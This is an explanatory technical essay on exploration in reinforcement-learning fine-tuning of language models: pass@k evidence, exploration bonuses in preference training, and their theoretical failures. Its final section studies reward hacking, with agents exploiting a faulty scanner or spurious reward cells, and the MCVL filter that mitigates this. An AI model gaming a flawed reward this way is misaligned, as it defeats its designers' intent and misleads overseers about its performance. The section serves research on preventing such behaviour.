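If all eight answers are A, they have the same reward and every advantage is 0, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The rewards then don't change the policy. The KL penalty doesn't either, because the model hasn't yet moved away from its reference. The next batch again has a 0.8% chance of containing B, so B takes 125 batches on average to appear once.

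When B appears among seven copies of A, its advantage is about 2.6 and each A's is about −0.4, so the update strongly favours B. Lowering β to 0.05 would raise B's share under the best policy to above 99.99%, but it wouldn't make B any more likely to appear in the first batch.

A third answer, C, can make B even rarer. Suppose C is slightly better than A and common enough to appear in most batches, so training makes it more likely. If the penalty is weak or absent and C's probability reaches 99.99%, B's probability is at most 0.01%, at least ten times lower than when training began.

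A real model trains on many prompts, and an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. B may therefore become more or less likely before the model has ever sampled it.

### How much data passive sampling can need

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) use the term "passive exploration" for relying on a model's own randomness to find new answers. They analysed Online DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons instead of fitting a separate reward model. In each round, the current policy generates two answers, the overseer picks one, and the program refits the policy to all the comparisons so far.

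Their result covers a single decision with two possible answers and any β below about 0.087. For each such β, there is a reference policy with which Online DPO can fail for at least

½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds. Throughout that time, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, every policy it produces scores at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of the penalised objective. The formula gives 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The number of comparisons needed can therefore grow exponentially in 1/β.

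This is a worst case, and the reference policy in it changes with β. For any one model, lowering β lets the best policy favour rarer answers, but it doesn't change how rare B is to begin with. If B's reward is 1 higher, the best policy favours B whenever B's starting odds exceed e^(−1/β). That threshold is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1 but less than 1 in 10⁴³ at β = 0.01, so the best policy could almost always give an answer that nobody would ever see the starting model produce.

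The theorem doesn't show how often real models are in this position. Its two answers, A and B, are unrelated, so the model can't learn anything about B from A.

### Does training reach answers the starting model never gives?

Researchers can test this on maths and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. Training a model with these checks as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checker makes fewer mistakes than a reward model, so failures are better evidence about exploration.

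The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It can fall while single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rises. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training raises the chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

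In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths, programming and visual problems. In several model families, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

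Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school maths problems, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 it solved. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher when each model had many attempts per problem. Making the trained model's output more random didn't close the gap either.

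They also tested a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting policy. Pass@1 was similar with and without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower with it. This is only one setting, but it is evidence against relying on the penalty to preserve the starting policy's rare answers.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues checked which questions each model gained and lost, mostly with 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, whose developers had argued that long training can reach new solutions. These are some of their totals:

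| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

If a model solves a question only once in several thousand attempts, whether that question counts as solved can depend on luck. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain the Phi4 result but not 48 gains against 175 losses. Still, the models kept most of what they could already do and became far more reliable at it. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for its base model, though both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

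Some newer evidence for the same view is weaker than it looks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but it already solved them on 23.5% of single attempts, so they were within its reach before training.

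*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to models committing to a wrong approach based on a limited number of samples. It argues that increasing randomness equally for all problems is a poor remedy, because easy problems benefit from concentrating on one approach while borderline problems need variety.

### When training does go further

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose problems that a model was very unlikely to have seen. They invented a programming language for puzzles in which robots carry strips of coloured tape and the program must accept the right robots. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress, as expected when every advantage is zero.

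The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, when hardly any of its programs were fully correct. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before suddenly climbing to nearly 100%. The partial credit had made full solutions just common enough for ordinary training to find and reinforce. The same approach failed on a harder family of problems, where the model never produced a fully correct program.

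In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the researchers controlled the pretraining too. They trained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, one rule at a time, and then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step, although its pretraining included no examples of this.

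The model trained only on the three easier levels, where the pretrained model solved 62.5%, 18.75% and 6.25% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. By solving these problems, it learned shortcuts that also worked on harder ones, so it didn't have to find a complete solution to the hardest problems by chance. But models that had rarely seen several reductions in a row during pretraining never reliably learned the shortcuts.

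The harder problems had the same rules as the easier ones, but their ordinary solutions were too long for the 256 tokens the model could write. The experiment shows that training can find shorter methods that the starting model practically never used. It is weaker evidence about problems the starting model couldn't solve at any length. A test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits used the same kind of limit. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four rising levels of difficulty in 16 attempts, while its starting policy rarely solved any in 1,024.

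Training may also extend a model's abilities further when the model can use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. They gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. Training raised the number solved from 77 to 81, with five questions gained and one lost. They call this a substantial expansion, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

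These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Training stalls when every attempt fails, but it can get much further if partial credit or easier problems provide a first success. The maths results show that ordinary training often doesn't find a way to that first success, and can lose some answers while making others reliable.

### What a supervised warm start changes

Fine-tuning a model on example answers before reinforcement learning, called a warm start, can raise the probability of a rare answer. If it raises B from 0.001 to 0.05, a batch of eight contains B 34% of the time instead of 0.8%. If the fine-tuned model also becomes the reference policy, B's deduction at β = 0.1 shrinks from 0.69 to 0.30 for the rest of training. But if the examples all show A, and B's probability falls to 0.0001, B becomes ten times rarer and its deduction grows to 0.92 with that model as the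 reference.

Experiments have found that training can either widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained the same base model on the same maths dataset in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while DAPO, a relative of GRPO, reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of questions with one attempt and 55% with 256, compared with 36% and 67% for the fine-tuned model. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed.

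In Zhai and colleagues' search tasks, imitation narrowed the range of questions a model could solve. They fine-tuned one model on 200 expert search sequences and trained another by reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems. The imitating model solved 73 of the two-step questions, down from 77 before fine-tuning. The other model solved nine questions that the imitating model couldn't, while the imitating model solved only one that the other couldn't. That difference is harder to attribute to chance than the drop from 77 to 73. The 200 examples, built from annotated answers, may have been too few or too uniform, but the comparison didn't test this.

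The content of practice matters as well as its difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained a model on simple tape puzzles, then on one of two intermediate puzzle families, and finally on the target family. After practice in matching patterns, the model achieved near-complete success on the target, which also involved finding patterns, but after practice on numerical puzzles of similar difficulty, its success rate remained low.

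Rejection fine-tuning samples a model's answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model on the rest. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' string task, it improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off. The model tried plenty of new steps, but many were invalid, and training reinforced any invalid step that appeared in an answer with the right final letter. GRPO also uses the failed attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning would train the model to repeat the shortcut because it appears in correct answers. GRPO would make the shortcut less likely because it is more common among the failures.

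### Starting partway through a solution

A designer can also help the model reach a first success by writing the beginning of the answer for it. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, so about 0.8% of batches of eight attempts contain a success. If the prompt includes the first seven steps, the model succeeds on average once in eight attempts, and about 66% of batches contain a success.

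*POPE* (2026) uses this idea, with the opening of a human-written or other trusted solution as the hint. The model writes the rest itself and learns from the reward. Such hints are often needed. On one large set of maths problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct found a correct answer to fewer than half, with 32 attempts at each. According to *POPE*, these solutions can guide exploration even when they are poor examples for the model to imitate.

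The model eventually has to work without the hint. In the ten-step example, once it has learned the last three steps perfectly, it only needs to get the first seven right, so its chance of success from the beginning rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128. If it always received the hint, it would never practise those seven steps. The benefit therefore depends on later shortening the hint, mixing in attempts without one, or the model learning something from the later steps that also helps with the earlier ones.

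*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its openings from correct answers that a different policy has already produced. It reports that a relatively small collection of these answers is enough to make problems trainable when the model's own attempts almost never succeed, but warns that imitating the answers in full can reduce variety if they are unlike what the model would write. Sun and colleagues tried a related method, adding up to three of the model's own earlier successes to each new group of attempts. The breakthrough came sooner, but the model then took longer to reach its final performance.

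Training can also limit help to the problems that need it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) samples many answers to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, then has a teacher guide the model on a small number of them. Groups in which every attempt had failed begin to include successes, which GRPO can reinforce. This method improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR did.

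All these methods need a correct solution or a capable teacher, and a hint that starts the model on a poor approach can keep it from finding a better one. If the first seven steps commit the model to approach A, it will practise finishing A and won't become any more likely to try the better approach, B.

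## Do exploration bonuses in preference training lead to new answers or familiar ones?

An exploration bonus can push a language model toward rarer answers, keep it close to familiar ones, or have no effect, depending on the bonus's form. Three methods from May 2024 added bonuses to training on an overseer's comparisons, so that a model wouldn't have to find good answers by chance. Later papers have criticised both the form of the bonus and the choice of answers the overseer compares.

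### The loop that the bonus changes

Online preference training repeats four steps. The program fits a reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, updates the policy to increase that reward minus the KL penalty, samples pairs of answers to new prompts, and asks the overseer which answer in each pair is better.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) merges the first two steps. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives the reward in terms of the policy:

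r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Raising an answer's probability above its reference value therefore amounts to giving it a higher reward. Z, the number that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1, is the same for every answer to a prompt. It cancels in a comparison of two answers, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] )

Here y₊ is the answer the overseer preferred, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

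### Fitting the most hopeful reward model

Suppose the overseer has compared answers A and B many times but has never seen C. The comparisons determine the difference in reward between A and B but don't constrain C's reward. Optimism under uncertainty means acting on the most favourable estimate the evidence allows. Here that means assuming C's reward is high until the overseer has judged it, which leads the model to try C, much as optimistic initial values lead an agent to try every action.

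Measuring how uncertain a large model's reward estimates are takes a lot of computation. The 2024 methods avoid this by choosing the reward model that minimises

(error on the comparisons) − α × (highest penalised reward any policy could earn)

If two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, this method picks the one that predicts a higher reward. The weight α sets how much worse the fit can be in exchange for a higher predicted reward.

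Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, point out a catch. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the fit unchanged but raises the promised reward by 5, so the program could satisfy the bonus without learning anything. Their method, VPO, prevents this by requiring the rewards to average zero over answers from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. The highest penalised reward is β log Z, so averaging the formula for r(y) over π_cal gives

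β log Z = −β Σ π_cal(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The bonus then becomes one extra term in the DPO loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), instead subtract the reference policy's average reward, which has the same effect as using the reference policy for calibration. Xie and colleagues, who showed how badly passive sampling can fail, arrived at a similar term for their method, XPO.

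| Method | Answers the overseer compares | Term added to the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | α × sum of log π(y) over the reference policy's answers |
| SELM | The best and worst of one new answer and two stored ones | αβ × average of log π(y) over the reference policy's answers |
| VPO | Two from the current policy | αβ × average of log π(y) over the calibration policy's answers |

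Training minimises the whole loss, so in each method the extra term lowers the probability of answers from a fixed or earlier policy. The freed probability has to go to other answers.

### Which answers gain?

Suppose the reference policy gives A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. Cutting A to 10% and giving the freed probability to B and C in proportion to their original shares raises SELM's bonus by 1.76, before the bonus is weighted. Cutting C to 0.1% raises it by only 0.01. Exactly minimizing the loss would therefore strongly favor moving away from the familiar answer, as far as the comparisons allowed.

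Real training takes small steps, and the first steps look different. If the policy is a softmax over one adjustable score per answer, the extra term changes each score in proportion to π(y) − π_ref(y). The two policies start out equal, so at first the term changes nothing. Suppose the comparisons then move the policy to 80% A, 19% B and 1% C. The term then lowers A's score, raises B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. It amplifies a change that the comparisons began, and C's probability rises only slightly, because A's score falls.

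This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' analysis, in which the term mainly lowers the probability of answers with a low implicit reward, meaning those that have become less likely than under the reference policy. They present this as an advantage over plain DPO, which they say favours unseen answers indiscriminately. But it also means that the term does little to raise the probability of an unsampled answer until something else, such as training on similar answers, makes it more likely.

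### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual theory behind these bonuses is wrong. They take the plain form of the bonus, the highest penalised reward any policy could earn, and prove that it has no effect on the policy under a KL penalty.

The proof is short. The bonus equals

β log Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

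Substituting β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] for r(y) turns each term in the sum into π(y). These probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the bonus is zero for every policy and training minimises the ordinary DPO loss.

The replacement leaves out β log Z, but restoring that term doesn't fix the bonus. The program could then raise the bonus by adding a constant to every reward, without changing the comparisons it predicts or the best policy. Mei and colleagues had noticed and removed this same problem.

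The lemma therefore doesn't apply to the losses that the 2024 methods train on. SELM's subtraction leaves β times the KL divergence of the reference policy from the current one, which depends on the policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that SELM's extra term remains. They also classify all three methods' bonuses, as implemented, as special cases of their own framework, which they prove to be optimistic. They write in their abstract that existing bonus methods often fail to achieve optimism, but the lemma shows this only for the plain form.

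Two narrower criticisms remain. First, VPO's proof requires a fixed calibration policy, but its implementation replaces samples from that policy with rejected answers, which change as the model trains. Second, the adjustments that fix the 2024 bonuses depend on the KL penalty and don't carry over to other ways of measuring distance from the reference policy.

With other measures, the plain bonus can be worse than useless. If the penalty is the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies, the bonus becomes

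Σ π_ref(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

This is SELM's term with the sign reversed. Its maximum is zero, when the policy matches the reference. If the reference gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, moving the policy to 80%, 19% and 1% lowers the term to −0.04. Li and colleagues prove that the plain bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference for a wide class of measures.

They tested the plain bonus on Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-SFT. With the KL penalty, its scores were identical to DPO's, as the lemma predicts. With two other penalties, forward KL and one based on the Hellinger distance, its win rate was lower than DPO's in three of four comparisons.

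### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues' replacement, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), adds a term to the reward inside the bonus to offset the pull toward the reference policy. Under a KL penalty, the bonus becomes an average, over the reference policy's answers, of a function that falls as π(y) rises. They tried three such functions: −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π).

Their definition of optimism requires the bonus to favour raising an answer's current probability less when the answer is more common under the reference policy. GEB provably meets this condition. But the condition compares answers with the same current probability and different reference probabilities, and no such answers exist at the start of training, when every answer's current probability equals its reference probability.

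In the example with A at 90%, B at 9% and C at 1%, the −π bonus at first lowers A's score and raises the other two, as intended. The 1/π bonus meets the formal condition but at first does the opposite, favouring the most familiar answer. Halving C's probability doubles its contribution to the average of 1/π, from 1 to 2, so the easiest way to increase this bonus is to make the rarest answer even rarer.

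In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to answers the overseer rejected, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. All three functions then push the model further from the rejected answers. The freed probability can go to new answers or familiar ones, and the formula doesn't determine which.

Measurements suggest that GEB directs some exploration toward less familiar answers. In the last round of training, answers that the reference policy would rarely give were more common from models trained with GEB than from models trained with DPO. But the variety of the text barely changed. With DPO, 84.2% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 84.2% to 84.5% with GEB.

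### When the overseer compares the wrong answers

Even a bonus that favours uncertain answers can fail if the overseer's comparisons don't resolve the uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, using two examples with three answers each.

In an example for VPO, answer A has a true reward of 1, while answers B and C have 0. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and the calibration policy gives A more than half the time. VPO draws both answers in a pair from the current policy. In the first round, there is a 44% chance that neither answer is A, in which case the overseer learns nothing about A.

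VPO measures rewards relative to the calibration policy, which mostly gives the untested A. The most optimistic estimate is therefore that B and C are far better than A, so the program gives A the lowest possible reward and at least one of the others the highest. If the highest reward allowed is 1 and β is 0.1, the next policy gives A at most once in about 22,000 answers. The overseer keeps comparing B with C, which doesn't show how either compares with A.

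Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, every policy after the first scores at least 0.5 below the best achievable value for

½ exp(r_max/β)

rounds, where r_max is the highest reward allowed. With these numbers that is about 11,000 rounds, and at β = 0.02 it is more than 10²¹. Regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy, therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds for an exponentially long time. No positive choice of α avoids this.

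The example depends on an unusual calibration policy. It doesn't cover calibration to the uniform reference policy, and Mei and colleagues calibrated to the reference policy in their small simulations. The example is also consistent with VPO's guarantee. Under that guarantee, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds T, apart from logarithmic factors, but the bound includes a multiplier of exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward model's parameters. At C = 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 163,000. Ignoring the other factors, the bound drops below one unit of regret per round only after about 26 billion rounds.

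### Comparing against a poor answer

An obvious fix is to compare each new answer with one from the calibration policy, as XPO does with the reference policy. Xie and colleagues' guarantee for XPO holds even if the starting model rarely gives good answers, and unlike VPO's, it does not depend exponentially on β.

Li and Yan's second example shows that the program can still fail to learn which of two high-reward answers is better. Suppose A has a reward of 0, B has 10 and C has 8, and the reference policy gives A 99.8% of the time, so nearly every comparison is between A and one of the others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the overseer prefers B to A 99.995% of the time and C to A 99.97% of the time. These figures are too close for the program to rank B and C, although an overseer who compared the two directly would choose B 88% of the time.

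The lower bound here is milder. With probability at least 1/64, the policy stays at least 0.01 below the best value for about 1,000 rounds. The number of rounds grows in proportion to how rare good answers are under the reference policy, up to a limit exponential in the highest reward. The proof also assumes a fixed reference policy, but in practice SELM replaces its reference with the latest model after every round.

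Li and Yan's own rule compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and uses the latest policy for calibration. In the second example, once both policies have moved away from A, the overseer often sees B next to C. Their upper bound on regret grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

The bound grows at close to the square root of T when β = 0.02, and as T^(2/3) when β = 1. It depends only polynomially on the highest reward and the number of possible answers. When β is small, a badly matched reference policy raises the bound only slightly. If the policy gives a bad answer 1,000 times as often as a much better one, the main term of the bound grows by a factor of only about 1.15 at β = 0.02.

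A weakness of the analysis is that it treats every answer as unrelated to the rest and leaves out prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so even a bound that is polynomial in that number has no practical meaning for a language model. Li and Yan report no experiments in their main text, so the case for using their rule on real models rests on the reasoning behind it.

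### Measuring the uncertainty directly

In their 2026 analysis of f-divergences, a family of distance measures that includes KL, Wu and colleagues also compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, but they use a different bonus. They add more to an answer's reward the more two reward models that agree on past comparisons could disagree about its advantage over the current policy's answers. Because this bonus is calculated directly from uncertainty about the reward, Li and colleagues' lemma doesn't apply to it.

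Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. This is because, near the best policy, a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the error squared. If errors shrink like 1/√t, the loss in round t shrinks like 1/t, and these losses add up to roughly log T. Over 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9, while √T is 100.

The bound is also proportional to 1/β and to a measure of how complex the set of possible reward models is. For linear reward models, the bound on that measure itself grows with log T, so the total is closer to (log T)². The result assumes a finite set of reward models that includes the true one, and rewards between 0 and 1, so it doesn't address the wide reward ranges in Li and Yan's second example. The distance measure must also meet technical conditions that forward and reverse KL satisfy but total variation does not.

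Computing the possible disagreement in every round can be too slow for large models, so Wu and colleagues propose a second algorithm that samples according to how sensitive the best policy is to changes in the reward. They prove that the gap in performance between its final policy and the best policy shrinks like 1/T.

Double Thompson sampling approximates the uncertainty with several reward models, much as the disagreement bonuses in robotics do. The program picks one reward model at random and selects the answer it scores highest, then repeats this until it has a different answer to compare with the first. Suppose four reward models all give A 0.5 and C 0.2, while one gives B 0.9 and the other three give it 0.1. B's average is only 0.3, so a program that used the average would never choose it. Double Thompson sampling always compares B with A, because each gets the highest score from at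 least one model, and never tries C. If B loses often enough, the one model's high score for B falls and the program stops choosing it.

Dwaracherla and colleagues applied this approach to language models in 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite the work as a notable exception to passive exploration, but prefer their own bonus because it doesn't require fitting several reward models. A more basic limit, which Xie and colleagues note, is that the method doesn't update the language model. Choosing which answers to compare can make better use of the overseer's time, but it doesn't make the model more likely to write an answer it almost never gives. The bonuses in XPO, SELM and VPO at least act on the policy itself.

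### What the benchmark scores measure

The regret bounds and the failure lemma are theorems, but the regret bounds assume that the overseer's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. SELM's guarantee covers a variant closer to XPO, not the version its developers ran. Testing whether bonuses improve real language models takes experiments, and these usually use other models in place of the overseer and the final judge.

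SELM and VPO were both tested on Zephyr-7B-SFT, a small chat model. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, provided the feedback during training. The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with a fixed alternative. The win rates are adjusted for length because such judges tend to favour longer answers.

| Round | DPO | SELM | VPO |
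|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 20.52 | 22.53 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 21.84 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 24.25 | 22.15 |

SELM scored higher than DPO only in the last round, and VPO scored higher than DPO only in the first. VPO and SELM have identical second-round scores and identical unadjusted win rates for that round, which may be a copying error. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM finished at 34.67 and DPO at 33.17, though DPO's best round reached 33.91.

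In a separate test on summarising, Mei and colleagues found that VPO's win rate fluctuated more than DPO's during training but eventually became higher. They suggest that the more varied answers slowed learning at first. In what they call a proof-of-concept experiment, Xie and colleagues report that XPO performed as well as versions of DPO while using significantly less preference data.

Li and colleagues ran all the methods in the same training loop, with a reward model as the overseer. These are the win rates, in percent, against the model each run started from, using the KL penalty:

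| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, −π | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 74.98 |

The earlier bonuses did worse than plain DPO in three of six comparisons. Every version of GEB beat DPO, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, but its best version beat the best earlier method by only 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, the −π version raised Llama's score from 25.72 to 28.27. The arctanh version lowered it to 24.90, although this version had the highest win rate in the other test.

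A higher win rate also doesn't show that a model has found new answers, because it could have become better at choosing among familiar ones. Li and colleagues' maths experiment is more informative, because a program checked the solutions. They removed the problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. Given 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved an average of 56.9% of problems across three benchmarks after DPO, and between 61.9% and 62.8% after GEB.

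The gain suggests that the bonus helps a model reach correct answers it doesn't usually give. It's less clear how unusual those answers were, because a problem that the starting model solves on 30% of attempts would still have a 49% chance of passing the two-attempt filter. The comparison also leaves out the starting model, so it can't show whether GEB found solutions that the starting model would have missed in 16 attempts.

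## Does steering toward approved actions prevent reward hacking or protect the overseer's errors?

Steering can do both. If an overseer leads an agent to the intended behaviour early, the agent may never find a flaw in its reward, but it may also never find a better action that the overseer underrates. In experiments from 2026, starting with the intended behaviour was not enough to stop agents from reward hacking. Two methods did stop it on small tasks, one by filtering what the agent learns from and the other by removing reward for distant consequences. Both methods can also preserve the overseer's mistakes.

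### How a good habit can hide a flaw

Suppose the delivery robot's building has a faulty scanner in the basement. Holding a parcel against it earns a reward of 20, although nobody receives the parcel. The robot has already learned to ring the workshop bell and explores with ε = 0.1, so it takes any particular wrong turn 5% of the time. If the scanner is one wrong turn away, the robot finds it after 20 deliveries on average. If reaching the scanner requires two wrong turns in a row, the average is 400 deliveries.

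If the faulty scanner were behind ten doors, it would be as hard to find as the workshop was for the robot that had learned to give up. A robot can't detect beforehand which of the two is behind the doors, so a habit that keeps it from finding the scanner also keeps it from finding the workshop.

The protection is weak when the flaw lies close to the intended behaviour. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built such a flaw into a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target that moves between episodes. Holding the tip of the arm in one small region for 15 steps earned a bonus of 50. Random movements almost never triggered the bonus, but an ordinary agent consistently discovered it once a target appeared inside the region, because reaching for the target as intended also kept the tip there.

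In all seven tasks, including this one, the ordinary agents learned to hack, even though they started with values and stored experience from training without any hacking.

A bias that fades can't prevent this. PIES, for example, ends with an ordinary learner that follows the task's reward, including any flaws in it. A permanent bias could keep the agent away from the scanner, but also from good actions that the overseer dislikes.

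### Filtering what the agent learns from

Opryshko and colleagues' method, MCVL (Modification-Considering Value Learning), lets the agent explore as usual but discards some of its experience. It first trains a reward model and Q-values on a starting set of transitions (single steps, each with a state, action, reward and next state) that contain no hacking.

When a new transition's reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains one on the stored experience alone and the other on the same experience plus the new transition, with the same number of updates. It then runs both policies from the same starting states and gives each run the score

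r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + ⋯ + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Each r̂ is the reward model's prediction, and the Q-value estimates all reward after step n. The program stores the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

Visiting the scanner gives a reward of 20, but a reward model trained without any examples of it might predict 0. The copy that learned to visit the scanner would then score 0 and the copy that still rings the bell would score 9, so the program would discard the transition.

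Opryshko and colleagues prove that if every score is within ε of the policy's true value under the intended reward, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true value by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. (This ε is unrelated to the exploration rate.) Suppose ε is 1, and the policy's true value is 9 without the transition and 6.5 with it. The first policy scores at least 8 and the second at most 7.5, so MCVL rejects the transition. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so small losses could add up over many accepted transitions.

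The scoring error is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors that the reward model and the Q-values make anywhere. With the paper's usual gridworld settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.2ε_Q. A reward error of 0.1 can therefore shift a score by nearly 1.6, in tasks where no policy can earn more than 20. The researchers call the bound conservative, because both scores come from the same models and their errors partly cancel. But the largest error could well be in the states where hacking happens, and the starting data leaves those states out on purpose.

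### How well the filter worked

In one gridworld, the agent should push a box upward, but pressing a cell at the bottom earns a spurious reward of 5. An ordinary agent learned to press the cell repeatedly, which moved the box the wrong way, while MCVL learned to push the box up. On all seven tasks, MCVL's final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. In the box task, 300 training steps on the hack-free version were enough preparation in every run. Without that preparation, MCVL did no better than the ordinary agent. On the three simulated robot tasks, the extra checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

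Much of the benefit came from the clean starting data. The researchers also tried a simpler method with no filter, which froze the reward model after the initial training and replaced the observed rewards with its predictions. This method matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

The filter made a clear difference in a task where a shortcut crossed a forbidden cell. In the starting data, a supervisor was always present and using the shortcut always incurred a penalty. Later, the supervisor was present only half the time. Without the filter, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run of an agent trained on the true reward.

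### When the filter rejects good news

Now suppose the robot's starting data contains only front-desk deliveries, because that is what the overseer likes. On a random detour, the robot rings the workshop bell and earns 10. The reward model did not predict this, so the program runs its check. The copy trained on this transition chooses the workshop, which the models were never trained on and might value at 0. The other copy uses the desk and scores 4, so the program discards the transition that would have corrected the mistake.

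This doesn't violate the guarantee. The workshop route's true value is 9, so the score is off by 9. MCVL is guaranteed to accept only transitions that improve the true value by more than 18, and the real improvement here is 5.

Opryshko and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated initial models "can entrench bad preferences". However, the filter doesn't reject every new source of reward. When the researchers moved the 5-point cell to the top of the box task, where using it didn't interfere with pushing the box up, MCVL accepted every transition and learned the best policy. The robot's discovery is different because using the workshop means giving up the desk, to which the models already assign value.

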